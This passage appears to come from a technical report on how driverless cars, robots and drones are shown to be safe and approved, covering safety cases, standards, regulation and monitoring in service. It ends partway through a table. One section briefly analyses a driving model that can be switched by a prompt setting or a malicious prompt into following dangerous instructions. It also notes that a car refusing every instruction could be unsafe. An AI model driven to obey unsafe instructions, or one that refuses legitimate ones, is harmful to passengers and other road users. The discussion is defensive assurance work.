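Evidence from before road testing can save more. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a limited statement of what the assessor already believes. The assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief. If the car has no failures in *n* miles, the probability that its failure rate is at most *p* is at least

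θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the target death rate for the car is one-hundredth of the rate RAND used for human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets this target needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is no worse than human drivers. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 273 million, so the prior belief saves almost no road testing. One who starts out 95% sure needs no road testing.

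The saving is therefore only as sound as the reasons for the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on rigorous checks of a simple safety layer and on how often similar systems proved safe after passing similar checks. Simulation can also support it, as far as engineers have reason to trust the simulation. The researchers advise against using a fall in how often safety drivers take over. Takeovers could become less frequent because the routes are easier or the drivers are less cautious, and most takeovers are very different from the rare events that kill people.

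Even with good prior evidence, a developer will probably have to release a car before testing alone can show that it is safe enough. Civil aviation faced the same problem in the 1990s, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), which describes a staged approach called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a few cars and adds more as they drive safely. For example, 300,000 miles without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence that such failures happen no more than once in 100,000 miles. The next 20,000 miles would then bring at most 0.2 failures on average. If nothing goes wrong, the operator can justify a slightly longer next stage. The staged approach limits the harm if the developer's claims are wrong, but it makes passengers and other road users part of the test.

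## Writing and challenging the safety case

Before the first cars in a staged release carry passengers, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Simulation results, a proof about a safety layer and a few hundred thousand uneventful miles each cover different conditions and rely on different assumptions, so the decision also requires an argument that connects them. The safety case is that argument, written in enough detail for someone who didn't build the car to find the gaps.

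### Drawing the argument

Many developers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a different symbol for each kind of element. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together support an overall claim. The example below, with invented figures, concerns a driverless car and closed freeway lanes.

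| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that is either true or false | The car enters a closed lane at most once per million miles |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Freeways in daylight; software version 12 |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why once per million miles is low enough |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Treat planned and unplanned closures separately, and allow each half the total |
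| Sub-goal | One of the smaller claims | The car mishandles at most 0.5% of unplanned closures |
| Assumption | A statement the author relies on without proving it | The car meets at most 100 unplanned closures per million miles |
| Solution | Evidence | 600 unplanned closures in tests without a failure |

The 600 tests support a failure rate of at most 0.5%, at 95% confidence. With 100 unplanned closures per million miles, the car would enter a closed lane at most 0.5 times in that distance, which is half the allowance. A second branch, on planned closures, has to fit within the other half. If that branch also has 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. GSN lets the author mark places like this, where confidence in the argument needs a separate justification.

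The diagram shows that the result depends on the figure of 100 closures, which a reader could easily miss in a long report, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger. It can also show how much the case relies on learned models, a choice that Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to consider. The branch on unplanned closures relies on them heavily, because learned perception has to detect the cones. The branch on planned closures relies on them very little if a geofence built from published coordinates keeps the car out.

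### What three methods require

Three published methods help authors decide what a case should contain.

| Method | What it covers | What the author has to show | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A vehicle that drives without human supervision | The case is reasonably complete and well formed, with claims, argument, evidence and a hazard log | The design process |
| SACE | One autonomous system, up to its release | The system is safe inside its operating conditions and stays safe outside them | The definition of "sufficiently safe"; safety management in service |
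| AMLAS | One learned component | Its data, training, tests and integration meet safety requirements that come from the whole system | Whether the whole system's requirements are right |

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition of UL 4600. UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to its lists of topics. An independent assessor has to check the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a set of unofficial answers from a principal contributor, explains that this assessor can be internal and mainly audits completeness and traceability. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance. A weak argument could therefore pass the audit if all its parts were present.

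*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers robots and drones as well as cars. Whoever writes the safety case has to justify the chosen operating conditions and show that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough and that the design controls them. A separate branch of the safety case covers what happens when the system leaves those conditions. SACE deals with one system at a time, so it could miss a fleet-wide hazard like the surge of requests in the San Francisco power failure.

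SACE stops at subsystem requirements, and AMLAS continues from there for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct positions when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. This thorough process produces 34 pieces of evidence for a single component, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake.

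This translation suits a modular stack better than a VLA, which may not draw boxes. The author would have to write requirements for the VLA's movements, such as how far it must stay from a pedestrian, and show that the training data covers enough situations. AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset, but developers train some VLAs further by trial and error.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports what representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies expect from a safety case for an inspection robot. The case should cover fallbacks as well as normal operation, and state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Tests should also show that the safety system is independent of the AI, which would be hard if the safety system relied on the planner's cameras.

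### How safe is safe enough

SACE and AMLAS both require someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, explains that this decision is difficult partly because people may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person, and because autonomy introduces new risks while removing old ones.

A developer could require the car to be no worse than a careful human driver, to cause less harm on average than human drivers do, or to stay below a limit for each hazard. These criteria can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company has two versions of a car, with the following invented numbers of serious injuries per 100 million miles.

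| People at risk | Average human driver | Careful human driver | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 18 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| Road workers | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 22 | 36 |

Both versions reduce the average risk, and A reduces it more. If the limit for each group is the average human driver's rate, so that nobody is worse off than today, A fails because it injures twice as many road workers, and B passes. If the car has to match a careful human for every group, both fail, A for road workers and B for pedestrians and cyclists. Both would pass if the developer compared only the totals with a careful human's.

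The case for releasing A is that it would prevent 14 more serious injuries than B. The objection is that road workers would bear an extra risk while other people got most of the benefit. California's freeway ban on Waymo involved a similar conflict.

The careful-human criterion matches how people often judge a driver after a crash. But ordinary crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so the developer has to model how a careful driver would react. The criterion can also be too lenient, because a car with sensors on every side could avoid some crashes that even a careful human couldn't. Limits for each hazard are easier to trace to a part of the design, but a car that only just meets the limits for 50 hazards could still be dangerous overall. It seems best to set a limit for the total risk as well as for each group. The company could then release B, or fix how A handles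 lane closures.

Another weakness of comparisons with existing practice is that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A household robot may have no useful baseline. The British bodies also expect developers to compare design options and reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a robot that met every limit could still fall short if a cheap change would make it safer.

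### RAISE and cars that take instructions

A car that accepts spoken instructions has hazards that other driverless cars don't. For example, a passenger could tell it to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for building safety cases for such cars, and applies it to a driving model called SimLingo.

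RAISE normally starts with HARA, the car industry's usual hazard analysis. Yu and colleagues list five functions for SimLingo, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they work out what could happen if a function failed, rate the risk and set safety goals for the most serious cases. They then extend HARA with "Safe Events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a suitable instruction. If the car is told to reverse, for example, a hazardous event could be reversing with a pedestrian behind it, and a safe event could be backing away from a blocked road with nobody behind it. The instruction is the same in both, so analysts have to consider the surroundings as well as the words.

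The author turns the results into an argument using two GSN templates, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. The author fills in the details for each driving situation, divides the claims until each is small enough to be supported by a piece of evidence, and then looks for that evidence in the system's documentation.

Requiring both claims is the method's best feature, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but fail the second. Such a car could also be dangerous, for instance if a passenger saw a child the car hadn't detected and shouted "stop". But Yu and colleagues don't rate the risk of Safe Events, so their analysis could underestimate the harm from a wrong refusal.

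Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, trained a model in the CARLA driving simulator, partly to refuse unsafe instructions. They took recorded scenes, calculated where the car would go if it followed a different instruction, and labelled each instruction as safe or unsafe after checking whether the car would hit anything. A setting in the prompt determines whether the model should refuse unsafe instructions or plan a path for any instruction, even one to drive into an object. The second mode tests whether the planned path matches the instruction, and the plan is not carried out.

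Yu and colleagues show that an author can apply their templates to an existing model and produce an organised argument. They don't report new tests of whether SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, and the earlier results don't establish this either. Renz and colleagues report that SimLingo followed about 73% of instructions, but they measured this in the mode where it is supposed to follow dangerous instructions too. It also completed 67% of 220 simulated routes without an infraction and failed on the other 72 or so. Each route is about 150 metres long, so the whole test covered only about 20 miles. The routes contain difficult situations, so this isn't its failure rate in ordinary driving, but the results are far from enough to call the car safe.

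SimLingo is poorly suited to two of the nine situations. It has only a front-facing camera, so it can't detect a pedestrian behind the vehicle before reversing. It also couldn't follow the instruction "Do a U-Turn", which Renz and colleagues attribute to the lack of U-turns in its training. Either a safety case for SimLingo would have to exclude reversing and U-turns, or the developers would have to add sensors and training.

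A road safety case would also need a measured refusal rate. To show with 95% confidence that the car wrongly accepts at most 1% of dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations, testers would need 300 correct refusals in a row for each, or 2,700 in total. They would need similar tests for wrong refusals. The developer would also have to test real cameras, misheard speech, delays on the car's own computer, and traffic that reacts to the car. In the scenes that produced SimLingo's labels, other vehicles followed fixed paths. A passenger could give an ambiguous or hostile instruction on the first day of service, but Yu and colleagues leave such instructions to future work.

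The SimLingo case also relies heavily on the learned model, because the same network drives the car and decides whether an instruction is dangerous. A separate plan checker could provide different evidence that dangerous instructions are rejected, provided it didn't miss the same dangers as the model.

### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer can learn a lot by starting with the assumptions. Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode", which presumably means that the setting for following every instruction is off. The reviewer should ask what keeps it off, because if a software fault or a malicious prompt could switch it on, all the claims about rejecting dangerous instructions could fail at once. In the freeway example, the weakest assumption may be the number of unplanned closures. If wildfires raised closures from 100 to 1,000 per million miles, a 0.5% failure rate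 would put the car in a closed lane five times per million miles, ten times the allowance for that branch.

A reviewer can next challenge evidence that looks independent but has a common source. Suppose 400 of the 600 closure tests were simulations and 200 took place on a closed course. If the same team designed every layout, both sets probably leave out layouts the team didn't think of. SimLingo has a similar problem, because the same procedure and simulator produced the labels for training and validation. If that procedure labeled a very close pass as safe because there was no collision, the model could learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it.

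The reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. According to a guide to GSN terms from fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any element, including context and assumptions. For the claim about unplanned closures, one defeater might be "a police car is blocking the lane and there are no cones". The author can test that situation, narrow the claim to exclude it, or leave the defeater in the diagram as an unresolved doubt. Deleting it because it seems unlikely would hide a risk that the person approving the release needs to consider.

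The reviewer then checks which version each result belongs to. If 400 of the closure tests used version 11, only 200 directly support a claim about version 12. Those 200 show a failure rate of at most 1.5%, which would allow 1.5 entries into closed lanes per million miles from unplanned closures alone, more than the limit for all closures. The author could argue that the update didn't affect how the car handles closures, but that new claim would need its own evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that outside suppliers may update a model without the system owner's control. A robot whose planner runs on a supplier's servers could therefore be using a different model from the one in its safety case.

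Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so a rough estimate is that the second reviewer's ten are about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two reviewers have found 16 and missed four. The estimated total is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same kinds of flaw, which is a good reason to choose people with different backgrounds.

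### Confirmation bias

Critics argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among several published criticisms, along with poor guidance on building arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic who developed STPA, argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show how it could be unsafe.

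A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A robotaxi company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same assumption.

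Defenders of safety cases reply that people can be just as biased when they fill in a compliance checklist, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to attack. Using defeaters also builds much of what Leveson wants into the method. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to generate defeaters with language models, which could widen the search for flaws with little effort. But a model that helped write the case may miss the same gaps when reviewing it.

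There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases make this bias worse or better. The Nimrod is a single case, discussed because it failed, and the 2018 study gathered practitioners' opinions, which can't measure a bias they may not notice in themselves. A more informative experiment would plant known flaws in several safety cases and compare how many flaws reviewers find when asked to confirm the argument and when asked to defeat it. Even without that result, a developer has good reason to ask at least one reviewer to try to defeat the argument, and to give that reviewer the authority to delay the release.

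## Getting approval for cars, robots and drones

A reviewer inside a company can delay a release only if the company allows it. The company may also need outside approval, depending on the machine and the country. Carmakers certify their own vehicles in the United States but need an authority's approval before selling them in Europe. Most robot manufacturers assess their own products. Drone operators who want to fly beyond the pilot's sight usually need permission from an aviation authority.

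### Self-certification and state permits

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply. None of the standards tests how well a car's software drives. According to EVWire, NHTSA is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic. Until it finishes, a car with the right equipment but a poor planner can meet every federal standard, and NHTSA's main remedy is a recall once it finds a defect.

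States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, while the state's Public Utilities Commission controls passenger services. The DMV's permits gave it the power to bar Waymo from freeways. Texas relies more on companies' own statements. It requires neither a human driver nor a driving licence while the automated system is on, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026).

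### The Cybercab inquiry

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the opening notice, puts the number of cars at about 1,000. The agency wants to know what data Tesla relied on, and whether Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a week later the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 detailed requests under oath.

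The missing brake pedal is the hardest point for Tesla to defend. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) quotes the braking standard: "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The order also covers standards for mirrors, warning lights, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. This is reasonable as engineering, since a warning light is useless if nobody is there to see it, but it is weaker as law. The sentence about foot control makes no exception for driverless cars. In June 2026 NHTSA also proposed changing the braking standard for driverless cars, which would hardly be necessary if they were already exempt. NHTSA has also asked whether Tesla certified the cars with a temporary steering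 wheel and pedals and then removed them. Federal law forbids manufacturers to disable required safety equipment, so doing so could break a different rule.

Tesla could have applied for an exemption, which allows a company to sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. WardsAuto explains that applicants have to provide a detailed analysis showing that their vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel, applied in August 2025 and received an exemption from parts of eight standards in July 2026. But the cap is far too low for Tesla's plans, which depend on building Cybercabs by the millions, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

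Tesla responded to NHTSA by the 30 October deadline and asked the agency to keep the entire response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. By then, NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab broke any standard. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of the response. Centrum.cz notes that the threatened fines, up to about $139 million, are for missing, incomplete or false answers, not for the car itself.

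Meanwhile, Tesla has continued to expand. By 17 November it had registered 773 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though some may not have been carrying passengers. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants To Sell You A Cybercab* (2026) reports that Tesla had also invited selected customers to buy one.

If NHTSA accepts all of Tesla's answers, that will show that the car's equipment is legal, but not that its planner detects pedestrians. To get an exemption, Tesla would at least have had to argue that the car was safe overall. The US currently requires less evidence of safety for the route that allows unlimited numbers of vehicles than for an exemption, which caps them.

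### Approval before sale

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for approving fully automated cars, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The manufacturer must present a safety case and test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Auditors check how the company manages safety. UN News (2026) adds that the simulators must meet credibility criteria. The car must also record safety data, and the manufacturer must keep reporting on how its cars perform after sale. The draft rules used a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

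The rules rely more on this evidence than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits learned planners, because a developer could train one to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations. But it leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. Under the 1958 agreement that includes the EU, Britain and Japan, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. If one authority accepts weaker safety cases than the rest, manufacturers have a reason to apply there. A guidance document should make decisions more consistent, but it was still a draft after a workshop in the spring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

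The United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. The American vote doesn't end self-certification, because the government would still have to write the requirements into national law.

The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an earlier date, about a month after the vote, but new regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take at least six months to enter into force. WAM also reports that the forum amended about 90 other regulations so they work for vehicles without driver controls. Countries that apply those amendments should avoid most of the argument over the Cybercab's pedals. For now, the EU allows at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each model a year, according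 to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules about who is responsible. Each approved car must have a company that answers for how it drives, and journeys with nobody in charge need a licensed operator. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety, which could have mattered in a case like Cruise's. The Act's safety principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot passenger services before then.

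### The car industry's own standards

These laws leave most of the engineering method to the manufacturer, who usually follows voluntary ISO standards. For a learned pedestrian detector, for example, three of these standards apply to different parts of the problem.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes the weights of a pedestrian detector. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components. Engineers following it would set requirements for the detector, check that the training data includes people in wheelchairs or dark clothing, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of the whole automated vehicle, including what the brakes and fallback do when the detector misses someone.

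ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful of these for a learned planner, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate, so developers who follow it still have to decide how many missed pedestrians are too many. It is also provisional, and ISO has to replace, convert or withdraw it within six years.

### Graded assurance levels

Cars, machinery and aircraft all have schemes that require stronger evidence for functions that could do more harm.

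| Scheme | Least to most demanding | Failure target at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ISO 26262 | A to D | Fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours |
| Performance level (PL), from ISO 13849-1 for machinery | a to e | Fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours |
| Design assurance level (DAL), for aircraft | E to A | Fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours |

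The levels aren't interchangeable, and the aviation letters run in the opposite order, with A the strictest. The failure targets don't measure software quality, because software doesn't wear out. For software, a higher level means more work during development. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A.

Meeting a failure target can make a learned component look safer than it is. Many robot safety functions need PL d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose a robot uses a camera and a neural network to stop for people, someone approaches ten times an hour, and the network misses one person in 10,000. It will miss someone every 1,000 hours on average, which is 1,000 times the PL d limit. The camera and computer hardware could still meet PL d, because nothing has broken when the network misses a person.

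ISO 26262 lets car developers split a level D requirement between two independent components. If a conventional safety layer meets level D by itself, the learned planner needs only ordinary quality management. This is probably the most practical way to fit a learned planner into the existing standard, and it is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to trust the model as little as possible. The two components must be independent, so the safety layer can't rely on the planner's perception.

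### Why code-based evidence doesn't fit a trained network

Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and then to a test. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program contains the rule

brake if (person ahead or cone ahead) and moving.

At level A, the tests have to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

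| Person ahead | Cone ahead | Moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the person, comparing the second and third shows the effect of the cone, and comparing the first and last shows the effect of moving. If someone had left the cone out of the rule by mistake, the third test would fail.

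A neural network's code mostly multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. Processing a single photograph can execute almost every line, and a few more photographs will probably cover the rest. The tests would then achieve complete code coverage even if the weights were random and the network couldn't recognise anyone. The weights determine how the network behaves, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "brake for pedestrians".

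If testers treat each unit in the network as a condition that is either on or off, 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large driving networks have far more than 300 units.

Checking the code is still worthwhile because it can show that the car's computer runs the network correctly, for example that it doesn't round the weights in a way that changes the output. Evidence about the network's behaviour has to come from its training data and tests, as in an AMLAS safety case. This evidence is weaker than what engineers can get for a simple rule. Even if the network missed nobody in 30,000 independent test images, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that it misses at most one person in 10,000.

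### Robots

In the EU, the manufacturer of a factory robot normally assesses it, signs a declaration that it meets the law and attaches the CE mark. The United States has no equivalent approval. Employers there have a general duty to protect workers from serious hazards, and robot suppliers usually follow industry standards.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools and surroundings. The new edition includes the rules for working near people from ISO/TS 15066, adds cybersecurity requirements, and gives more detail on how reliable each safety function has to be. The standard can work well for a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model if the safety functions don't depend on that model, but they won't stop the robot from doing something harmful slowly and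 gently.

ISO 10218 also assumes that a robot is safer once it stops and its motors lose power, which isn't true of a humanoid that needs power to stay upright. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance, whether on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, each manufacturer has to justify its own way of stopping safely, and the most convincing option is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. The draft covers industrial robots, so it won't settle how a humanoid should stop in a home.

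From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A planner is therefore outside this requirement unless it performs a safety function. A robot that uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model to move and a conventional laser scanner to stop probably won't need the assessment.

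A robot that relies on a learned camera system to stop for people might need the assessment. That depends on whether a network whose weights stay fixed after sale counts as self-evolving, which the wording leaves open to argument. If it doesn't count, a manufacturer could avoid the assessment by freezing the weights. That would be a poor result, because a frozen network can fail to detect a toddler just as easily as one that keeps learning.

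The regulation also requires that self-evolving machines with some autonomy don't act beyond their "defined task and movement space". An assessor can check this for a robot that only loads a dishwasher. But if the manufacturer defines the task as "help around the home", hardly any action is beyond it. The rule would be more effective if manufacturers had to list the tasks they had tested.

### Drones

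American drone pilots normally have to keep their aircraft in sight. Operators who want to fly beyond that range need individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace this case-by-case system with general performance requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA accepts, and operators would need a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate.

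The FAA's deadline for the final Part 108 rule is 7 December 2026. As of 3 December it hadn't issued the rule, which had been under White House review since July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a transport official who expected the final version to be close to the proposal.

The most disputed part of the proposal would often require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the first round of comments addressed this part, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026).

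The rule would make it easier for drones to detect aircraft, because picking up a broadcast is simpler than recognising a small aeroplane in a camera image. But avoiding drones would be hard for pilots. Suppose a light aircraft at 50 m/s meets a drone flying towards it at 25 m/s. FAA advice allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it, so the pilot would have to spot the drone from about 940 metres away. At that distance, a drone one metre across looks less than a millimetre wide at arm's length. Requiring every aircraft at these heights to carry an inexpensive transmitter would be safer, though some owners would object to the cost or the loss of privacy.

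In Europe, a drone operator's risk assessment (SORA) determines how much evidence the authority needs. EASA's guidance on machine learning divides applications into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with one, and at level 3 it acts much more independently. The 2024 edition gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. A drone that chooses its own inspection route without supervision would probably be at level 3, so the detailed guidance wouldn't cover it. The 2024 edition also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this guidance.

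The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process for machine learning in aviation. Its drafts supplement DO-178C by having developers trace safety requirements to the training data and the model's tested behaviour as well as to code. The drafts focus on models that developers train in advance and keep fixed in service. This is a sensible place to start, because test results are much harder to rely on if the model changes during flight. An applicant can use the process to meet legal requirements only if the aviation authority accepts it.

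DO-178C applies mainly to certified aircraft, and most small drones don't have to meet it. For many of them, a safety layer that follows ASTM's F3269 is a more realistic way to control a learned planner.

### What nobody yet requires

A general-purpose planner can accept open-ended requests and run on many different machines, and its supplier can update it on all of them at once. The approval routes above each apply to a particular vehicle, product or operation, and none includes separate approval of the planner.

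| Domain | Required in late 2026 | Voluntary | Not yet required of a general-purpose planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the United States | Manufacturer's certificate for the vehicle's equipment; permits in some states | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 | Federal evidence before sale that it drives safely |
| Cars under UN type approval | Approval before sale, including cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155; the new automated-driving rules should add a safety case from January 2027 | The same ISO standards, as supporting evidence | A measured rate of accepting dangerous instructions from passengers |
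| Robots | In the EU, usually the manufacturer's own assessment; from 20 January 2027, independent assessment of some learned safety functions | ISO 10218; ISO 25785-1 once finished | A tested list of household or factory tasks, and a measured rate of harmful plans |
| Drones | In the United States, individual permission to fly beyond sight until Part 108 takes effect; in Europe, authorisation for higher-risk flights | ASTM F3269, EASA's machine-learning guidance, ARP6983/ED-324 | Evidence that its choices are safe inside the airspace where it may fly |

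## Watching the system in service and correcting it

Approval applies to a machine as it was at the time of assessment. Afterwards the developer updates the software, the fleet expands to new cities, and the surroundings change, as when schools reopen after the summer. The operator therefore has to keep measuring how the machine behaves and, if possible, correct faults before they hurt someone.

### Releasing an update in stages

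A careful operator gives a new software version to a few machines first. Suppose an update makes each car drive past a stopped school bus about once in 500 days of service. If the operator installs it on 3,000 cars at once, they will pass about six buses a day. If the operator installs it on only 60 cars and waits two weeks, those cars can be expected to pass one or two buses, with about an 81% chance of at least one. The operator can then put the previous version back on the 60 cars.

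Releasing an update to a few cars first catches a mistake only if those cars meet the situation that the update affects. Sixty cars trying out an update in July would meet few school buses. The operator also has to notice the mistake, and a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't generate a crash report.

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 was on most of the company's cars by mid-September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted. The first school-bus violation that Waymo attributes to the release happened on 22 September, so the gradual roll-out gave no warning.

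### Signals that come before injuries

Serious injuries are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made a fleet more dangerous. Waymo's cars have about 0.011 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At five million miles a week, that is one every 18 weeks. If an update doubled the rate, the average wait would fall to nine weeks, and one crash still wouldn't show that the update caused it.

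Operators therefore also count leading indicators, which are more frequent events that tend to come before injuries. Examples are near misses, traffic violations, safety-layer interventions and unexpected requests for remote help. A good indicator rises when danger rises. Hard braking is a doubtful indicator because it can increase when a car drives more cautiously and decrease when a car stops detecting pedestrians.

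Each indicator needs a denominator too. Ten violations in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses are much worse than ten in 100,000.

Some of the most useful indicators test an assumption in the safety case. In the freeway example in the section on safety cases, the argument depends on a car meeting at most 100 unplanned closures per million miles. If the fleet's logs show 300, the argument no longer supports the claim, even if no car has entered a closed lane yet.

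### Deciding when to pause

An operator can set a threshold for each indicator before release. Suppose cars normally make one mistake in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, and the fleet has 5,000 such encounters a week. The fleet would then average one mistake every two weeks. The operator might decide to pause service near schools after three mistakes in one week.

| True rate after an update | Average mistakes per week | Chance of a pause in any week |
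|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Doubled | 1 | 8% |
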